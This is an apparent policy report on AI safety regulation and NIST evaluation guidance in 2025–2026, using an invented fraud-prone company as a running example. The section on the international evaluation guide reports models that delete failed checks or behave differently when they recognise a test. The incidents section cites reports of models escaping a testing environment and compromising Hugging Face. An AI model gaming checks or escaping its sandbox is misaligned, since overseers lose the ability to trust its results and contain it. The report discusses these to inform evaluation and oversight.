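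Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny from regulators, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden", according to National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Most leading American developers signed. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

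As of December 2026, there appears to be no harmonised standard for these models. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on standards for the Act, but the Commission's original request covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The code was meant to be temporary, but it remains the most detailed official text on what the Act's duties involve for the most capable models.

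### How a company accepts a risk under the code

Suppose Marlpit, the invented company whose model might help fraudsters, sells a model in Europe that is large enough to fall under the safety and security chapter. It would go through four steps:

1. Identify the risks. Marlpit must always consider four: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The last includes using deception to distort the behaviour of large populations, so mass fraud could fit, though a lone scammer probably would not. Marlpit then writes scenarios, which are similar to NIST's threat profiles.
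2. Analyse them. It tests the model, gathers other evidence and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimates can be numbers or descriptions.
3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For each of the four risks, Marlpit defines measurable "risk tiers" based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
4. Act on the decision. Marlpit may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to reduce them first, for example by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

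This is firmer than NIST's second draft, which six months earlier had dropped risk thresholds and softened the rule on release. The code also requires a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities and safeguards that people later bypass.

But Marlpit sets the tiers. It might use Squire's simulated furniture scam and place its second tier at the point where 60% of buyers pay. If 55% pay and Marlpit applies a ten-point margin, it has to treat the model as having reached that tier and strengthen its safeguards. If it had placed the tier at 80%, which is just as measurable, it could release the same model with ordinary safeguards.

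Marlpit must justify its choice, and the Commission's AI Office can question it. The Commission can also test the model and fine a company that breaks the law. Outsiders therefore have much more power than under a NIST guideline, but the code contains no figure they could compare with Marlpit's 60% or 80%.

The nonprofit evaluator METR has published a sample framework, based mainly on this chapter, that any company can copy. In its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), METR warns that it does not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels". This is a good reason not to treat a complete-looking document as evidence of safety. It doesn't prove that a compliant framework can be unsafe, because METR adds that the sample may not fully comply with the rules.

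### Outside evaluation, from the first draft to the final text

Before the final code, the experts published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Their provision on outside assessment dealt with a practice that few organisations could carry out.

Under the first draft, companies would enable independent experts to assess a model and its safeguards where appropriate, which left a lot to the company's judgement. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would require a company to obtain independent external risk assessments, including tests of the model, before selling a model with systemic risk, unless an exception applied. CCIA Europe, a trade group for technology companies, objected that such assessments were burdensome.

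The final code still calls for outside work before release, but limits it to testing the model. An outside team might report that Marlpit's model persuaded 55% of simulated buyers to pay. Marlpit would then decide whether that rate was acceptable, and nobody outside the company would have to endorse the decision before release.

Marlpit can skip outside tests for a given risk in two cases. One is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The other is when it searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

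The second exception is sensible if there are too few evaluators, since a model would otherwise be blocked because nobody was free to test it. However, a company could abuse it by offering low fees or difficult conditions. The AI Office could check for this by asking evaluators why they turned the work down.

The same shortage affects American plans. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Meeting that deadline would not ensure that two auditors reach the same conclusion about the same model.

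### California's reference to standards that barely exist

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports concern that companies will try to stay just below these thresholds.

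California's *SB 53* requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The framework must also cover the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes theft by deception if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight. Marlpit's fraud profile would probably still fall outside the definition, because thousands of small scams are not a single incident.

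IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports that Newsom remarked on the absence of "national AI safety standards" when he signed the law. Marlpit could cite NIST's voluntary risk framework as a national text and ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, as an international one. Neither sets a limit on dangerous capabilities. It is unclear whether NIST's unfinished misuse guidelines count as a national standard. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Until it is released, Marlpit could hardly explain to the public how it incorporates the framework.

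That leaves industry best practice, for which the Frontier Model Forum's papers are the obvious source. The largest developers can therefore help write the practices that the law requires them to describe. Marlpit could also comply with this part of the law by writing that it reviewed the existing standards and found none suitable for testing fraud, because the law requires a company to describe its approach but sets no minimum for how much it must adopt.

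The description is still useful, because a journalist could compare Marlpit's framework with its rivals' and ask why only Marlpit ignored a well-known test. As more standards appear, the law will require companies to explain how they approach those too, without needing to be amended. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), companies "can fill in" the requirements "as they establish best practices".

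Enforcement is the weaker part of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would therefore risk at most 0.2% of that revenue per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, the same company could face a fine of up to €15 million.

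SB 53 was partly an attempt to gather evidence for later laws, following the principle of "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group convened by Newsom wrote. From 2027, a state department will advise on updating the law's scope to reflect new standards and research, according to the California Legislature. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

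### The bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, none of the three main federal proposals had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
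| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

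The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 aimed for uniform national standards on transparency, audits and incident reports, to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not joined the revised version.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in having the government write the content. It would also let the NIST centre that produced the misuse drafts require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Rep. Sara Jacobs objects that companies currently "write their own rules" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

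Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. For over a year, the Secretary might therefore have to judge whether a model was too dangerous without the standards for judging it in force. Doing so is defensible in an emergency, but a company would find it hard to predict the decision or challenge it on technical grounds.

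Many supporters of regulation agree that the government should write the standards. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards. The next month, Sen. Maria Cantwell outlined a six-point plan that included mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026).

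Deciding what the standards should contain is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a federal proposal and found that its most important requirements relied on things that "do not yet exist", including methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors. The institute expected these to take years to build, but the proposal covered each in a single sentence. Giving the work to a government agency would remove a conflict of interest, but the agency would also lack these methods, measures and assessors.

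### Hazard levels within six months

The November 2026 proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would set a six-month deadline for filling some of those gaps. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control involving AI, and the safeguards each level requires. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

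The proposal is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Nuclear categories depend largely on how much of each radioactive material a building holds, and biosafety levels on traits of a germ, such as how it spreads and whether there is a treatment. Officials can look up or measure most of these things, but for an AI model they would need a test result that reliably indicates danger.

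The agencies could probably make the most progress on cyberattacks in six months, because evaluators can test for these directly and compare the results with real incidents. An official level might require strict access controls for a model that can take over a typical company network without help. For biological weapons, there are few if any real incidents involving AI, so the agencies would have to rely much more on expert judgement and should label those levels provisional.

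NIST had nine months for its first misuse draft and still left thresholds to developers, so six months looks ambitious. But the proposal has one clear advantage over the EU code and SB 53, because it would stop Marlpit from choosing between 60% and 80% after seeing its own results.

### Do rules help an immature field?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the choice as an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm.

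One argument for setting rules early is that if every large developer has to pay for outside tests, more people will train as evaluators and compare methods. Another is that deadlines force decisions. The EU's experts went from a first draft to a final code in eight months, while NIST's misuse guidelines remain unfinished more than two years after their first draft.

The 1970 US limits on car exhaust are a precedent. Congress ordered carmakers to cut some emissions by 90% within about five years, although they did not yet have the technology. The government later extended the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. This worked partly because engineers could already measure exhaust, so everyone could tell whether a new device was an improvement. Such measurements are often missing for AI misuse.

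Another car test shows the risk of writing a weak measurement into law. For years, European regulators measured fuel use with an undemanding laboratory test, and carmakers learned to do well on it. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, real carbon dioxide emissions were about 9% above the official figures in 2001 and 42% above them in 2015, as the official figures improved much faster than the cars did. AI developers could likewise train a model to refuse the exact prompts in a mandatory test, and the model could still help criminals who phrased their requests differently.

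A weak law can also use up the political will to regulate. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers could forestall stronger regulation later. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also raises concerns about rigid rules. It recommends institutions that can "update standards over time" and warns against writing today's industry structure into law.

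The two arguments apply to different kinds of rule. Duties to test, keep records, report incidents and let outsiders check the work are unlikely to lock in a bad method, because the methods can change while the duties stay the same. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's reporting duties partly because they should produce the information that later rules need. Writing a specific test or score into a statute is much riskier, so it would be better for an agency to set it and review it often.

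Flexible rules also have a drawback, since they let a company choose easy tests. It's too early to know how well the EU code will prevent this, because the AI Office could only begin enforcing the rules for new models in August 2026. Meanwhile, a regulator could check a test by having two teams run it separately on the same model. If one team put Marlpit's model at 55% and the other at 20%, the test would not yet be ready for use in release decisions.

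## Government guidance in 2026: measurement, monitoring and incidents

Much of NIST's work in 2026 aimed to help two teams testing the same model get the same result. AI 800-1, the unfinished misuse guidelines, covered the steps from anticipating how a criminal might use a model to deciding whether to release it. The next three documents in the series are narrower. They cover how to run an automated test, how certain its result is, and why it is hard to monitor a model after release. NIST also held a workshop on incidents and worked with other governments on testing, but none of this work covers how much risk is acceptable.

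### AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks

On 30 January 2026, the NIST centre then called CAISI released a draft of AI 800-2, which covers benchmarks (standardised sets of tasks) that software can grade without a person judging each answer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls the practices preliminary and says consistent methods are "only beginning to emerge". The draft is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems.

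It has three stages, which Marlpit, the invented company whose model might help fraudsters, could follow like this:

1. Define the objective and choose a benchmark. Marlpit writes down what it wants to know, such as whether its model can keep up a false identity through a long conversation. It then looks for a benchmark that measures this and considers whether the questions could have leaked into the model's training data.
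2. Design, run and debug the test. Marlpit chooses the prompts, the settings and the number of tries at each task. It has to balance comparability between models, closeness to real use, cost, and getting the best performance out of the model. It also checks for bugs in the test itself.
3. Analyse and report. Marlpit states how uncertain the score is, shares the details of the test and qualifies its claims. "The model got 55% of simulated buyers to pay" is a claim the test can support. "The model is unlikely to help fraudsters" is not.

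NIST labels some practices as "emerging", including publishing full test transcripts, and asked commenters which practices are emerging and which are established. SIIA and MIRI had both wanted something close to this for AI 800-1, but NIST included only a general footnote there about the state of the science.

NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and expects to write guidelines on other kinds of tests. For misuse, the main limit, as with the two fraud tests, is that a benchmark usually tests the model without a person using it. The three stages also end with a report and don't cover what Marlpit should do if the score is alarming.

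Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. As of early December, there is no sign that NIST has finalised it. In July, bodies from ten governments jointly issued the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide that still links to the initial version.

### The comments of March 2026

NIST did not plan to publish the comments, so the only letters available are those that commenters posted themselves. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton argued that a model's accuracy reveals too little about how it will behave. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, trying each task five times. Agents often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also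 make an agent fail.

The researchers divide reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves consistently, whether it copes with small changes, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. An accuracy score counts a wrongly formatted answer the same as a deleted database. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

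They wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of tries mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty, but repeated runs also show whether a model fails the same tasks each time. Suppose two models each complete 70 of 100 tasks. One fails the same 30 tasks every time, and the other has a 70% chance of success on each try at any task. An employer would probably prefer the first, because staff can learn which 30 tasks not to give it.

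For misuse, the preference reverses. A criminal who tries five times has a 99.8% chance of getting the second model to complete any one task at least once, whereas the first model will never complete those 30. Unreliability offers little protection against someone who can try again and recognise a success. The draft notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on a model's best or worst behaviour, and Marlpit would need to do that for fraud.

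A coalition of 18 civil-rights and civil-society groups was more concerned with what evaluators choose to measure. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on the National Fair Housing Alliance's test of whether language models steer homebuyers by race. The alliance found that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect such steering. Its staff also had to read the raw data to find invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The test also relied on a second model as the grader, so it would break if that model's provider withdrew it.

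The coalition, which included CDT and EPIC, wanted NIST to add tests for discrimination and stricter evaluation in fields such as housing, lending and employment. That is unlikely to succeed while the AI Action Plan calls for NIST to remove references to diversity from its risk framework. The coalition also wanted NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation uncovers harm, and such guidance matters just as much for fraud or biological weapons. Certifiers and insurers increasingly use evaluation results, and The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to address evaluation for certification.

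### AI 800-3 and the two meanings of a score

In February 2026, NIST released AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The report distinguishes between two measures that evaluators often report as one number. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions that the benchmark represents.

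Suppose Marlpit writes 100 scam scenarios and runs its model ten times on each. The model succeeds in 90% of tries on half the scenarios and 30% on the other half, so its average is 60%.

If Marlpit only wants to know about these 100 scenarios, the only source of error is chance variation in the results of the tries. The variance of a single try is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the easy scenarios and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the hard ones, or 0.15 on average. Over 1,000 tries, the standard error is √(0.15/1,000), or 1.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 57.6% to 62.4%.

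If Marlpit wants to know about scams of this kind in general, its estimate also depends on which scenarios its staff happened to write. Each scenario's success rate is 30 points above or below the average, so the variance between scenarios is 0.3² = 0.09. The standard error becomes √(0.09/100 + 0.15/1,000), or 3.2 points, and the range widens to about 53.6% to 66.4%. If Marlpit has promised stronger safeguards at 65%, its model is clearly below that threshold on the scenarios it tested but might be above it for scams of this kind in general.

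| Test | Margin of error for these scenarios | Margin of error for similar scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, 10 tries each | ±2.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| 100 scenarios, 1,000 tries each | ±0.2 points | ±5.9 points |
| 400 scenarios, 10 tries each | ±1.2 points | ±3.2 points |

Running the same scenarios a hundred times as often barely improves an estimate of how a model would perform beyond them, while writing four times as many scenarios halves the error. But new scenarios take expert time and repeated runs take only computing time, so a company is likely to add runs, which mainly improve the less important estimate of performance on the existing scenarios.

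Keller and colleagues also show how to analyze the same data with a generalized linear mixed model, an established statistical method that can estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's capability together. This reduces the error on generalized accuracy if the method's extra assumptions hold, which evaluators can partly check. The team tried it on results from 22 leading models on three common benchmarks.

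Two of the results summarised in NIST's *New Report* are relevant to misuse. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the tables, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On the fallacies, they were more likely to answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on another. Someone who can retry would gain more from the second pattern, but the difference doesn't show in the average score.

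The other result is that question writers' difficulty ratings for a graduate-level science test were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. This should concern developers who assume that a model that fails easy laboratory questions will also fail hard ones.

These methods make a score less misleading, but it still applies only to "similar" questions. Marlpit's range covers the sort of scam its staff would think of, but fraudsters look for whichever scam works best. Nobody has a full list of scams to draw a fair sample from.

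### AI 800-4 on monitoring after release

A developer who can't predict misuse from tests can monitor for it after release, as both drafts of AI 800-1 recommended. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what makes this difficult. NIST published the report as AI 800-4 in March 2026. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

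The report sorts monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects. Misuse falls under security. Marlpit might use the categories to notice that its engineers check for outages every minute but nobody is responsible for looking for scams.

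Most of the report describes problems, and many of them would affect Marlpit:

- There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods. One participant described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against".
- Each company sees only part of what happens. If a fraudster uses an app built on Marlpit's model, the app's maker may have the conversations, and privacy law or a contract may stop it from sharing them.
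- Databases of AI incidents use different criteria, so Marlpit can't simply add up their counts of fraud.
- Human reviewers may not keep up as the number of users grows.
- It is often unclear what a company should do once it notices something odd.

The report also lists open questions, such as who should monitor systems, how often, and whether riskier systems need more monitoring. NIST's list is close to the inventory of unsolved problems that commenters wanted in 2024, but it covers only monitoring.

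The report's evidence is mostly opinion. Two reviewers sorted the workshop notes and excerpts from papers by theme, which shows what experts consider missing but not how often monitoring fails or which gap causes the most harm. The report came out almost a year after the workshops. Four of its eight authors had left NIST by then, which may partly explain the delay and suggests that the agency was losing people who knew the subject.

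### What ten governments agreed on

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of shared practices and open questions two months later, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

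The July guide turns this into advice for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. They should set an objective before they start and define exactly which ability they want to measure. They should try to draw out the model's abilities as far as that objective requires, record whether its safeguards were on, and run each question several times. If another model grades the answers, people should check a sample of its grades.

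Evaluators should also read transcripts to see how a model got its score. A model may look up the answers online, delete a check that it failed, or behave differently because it has recognised that it is being tested. Evaluators should report any sign that a model recognised a test, but finding no sign is only weak evidence that it did not. The network treats how to measure awareness that a model does not express as an open research question. It also has not decided which steps evaluators with little money should prioritise, or whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice.

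The guide recommends that evaluators not tune their prompts on the questions they use for the final score, because that can inflate the result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning, a handful for early exploration, and 20–30% for the final score. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. If Marlpit kept 22 of its 100 scenarios for the final test, its margin of error for similar scenarios would grow from 6.4 points to about 13.5. To follow the recommendation and still give a precise score, many tests of dangerous capabilities will need more questions than they have.

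The guide builds on AI 800-2, so agreement among the ten members is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusions independently. It does show that the other governments could accept much of the American approach.

The guide also has a narrow scope. The table lists some of the subjects it leaves out and what a developer would need them for under the second draft of AI 800-1.

| Outside the network's guide | Why AI 800-1 needs it |
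|---|---|
| Safeguard testing and red-teaming | To show that safeguards work before relying on them |
| Evaluations of AI agents | To see whether a model can carry out an attack itself |
| Human uplift studies | To measure how much a model helps a person |
| Assessment of expert-level skills | To test specialised biological or chemical tasks |
| Interpretation of results | To decide whether and how to release a model |

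Some of these limits are reasonable. The network expects new evaluators to start with automated tests. It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, points to more detailed guides on agents and uplift studies, and says it may cover other methods later. Leaving out interpretation is a more serious problem, because two evaluators who get the same score could still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

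### Incidents

Incident guidance deals with harm that has already occurred or is under way, so it depends less on predicting what a model can do. NIST held a workshop on incident management on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings as IR 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the findings cover cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

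This scope is wider than that of AI 800-1, which covers only deliberate misuse. That makes sense because, in the first hours after an incident, nobody may know whether a person or the model was at fault. If an agent running on Marlpit's model emptied a customer's bank account, Marlpit would have to preserve the records and warn others before it knew whether a thief had given the instruction.

The findings cover current practice, gaps and who is responsible for what. NIST plans to update its general guide to handling cyber incidents and explore new resources for model developers. It also wants to clarify how developers, users and the companies that deploy models should coordinate.

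Incidents can also happen before a model is released. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentioned reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation of advanced models.

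Good incident records could eventually help show how misuse test scores relate to actual harm, which is the weakest part of this testing. The Princeton researchers point to aviation, where anonymous, structured reports have greatly improved safety. For AI, investigators would have to record which model a criminal used and what it contributed, then compare that with the model's earlier test results.

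### The new name and the move towards the White House

Little more than a year after CAISI was given its name, the government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported on 30 September that President Trump would make the change official and that he backed self-regulation by the industry. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) refers to an executive order that month. By 12 October, the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

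Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If federal documents now use it for all AI, they need another term for the few models that could cause severe harm. NIST's incident bulletin already uses the term "SI incidents", while ISO and IEC still write standards on "artificial intelligence". The change doesn't alter any test, but it makes it harder to agree on shared terms.

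A change in who runs the centre could matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

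It is unclear whether the three officials have moved. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reported on 20 November that Cairncross has since left the White House. Moving the three officials could give people who understand the tests more influence over decisions about models. It could also make it harder for outsiders to tell technical findings from political ones, and would leave CAISSI with fewer senior staff to finish its guidelines.

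### Measurement first, or the harder question dropped?

NIST's work in 2026 fits the view that standards mature by starting with measurement. The agency pointed to a lack of metrics in 2024 and has since worked on much of what was missing. Besides the AI 800 series, it launched a testing programme with hidden questions in July and released a draft of another measurement framework, AI 200-2 (NIST, 2026), in August. Its November draft on uplift studies covers one of the subjects the network left out. AI 800-2 also cites the misuse guidelines, so the centre had not simply discarded them by January.

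NIST arguably dropped the harder question. Better benchmarks won't settle how much fraud is acceptable, because no experiment can. NIST could still have advised developers to set their limits before testing, as the Center for AI Policy had requested. That advice requires no new science, but none of the 2026 documents addresses it.

Waiting for better measurement also looks riskier after METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and found that the length of the tasks models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown about sevenfold between the release of the AI 800-2 draft and early December. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. A test with 200 human attempts at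 tasks of that length would take one person about three years of work.

METR's finding strengthens the case against writing today's tests into a standard. But if models keep improving faster than the tests, measurement may never be good enough to set limits. Developers would then need rules for acting under uncertainty, such as treating a model as dangerous when no available test can show that it isn't.

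NIST's decision to start with measurement therefore explains what it published better than what it left out. The government still makes judgements about risk, because CAISI has a role in the White House framework for testing frontier models before release, and someone has to decide what the results mean. But the framework was still secret in September. Developers could read and criticise AI 800-1 before deciding whether to follow it, but under the framework they may learn what risk the government considers acceptable only when officials object to their models.
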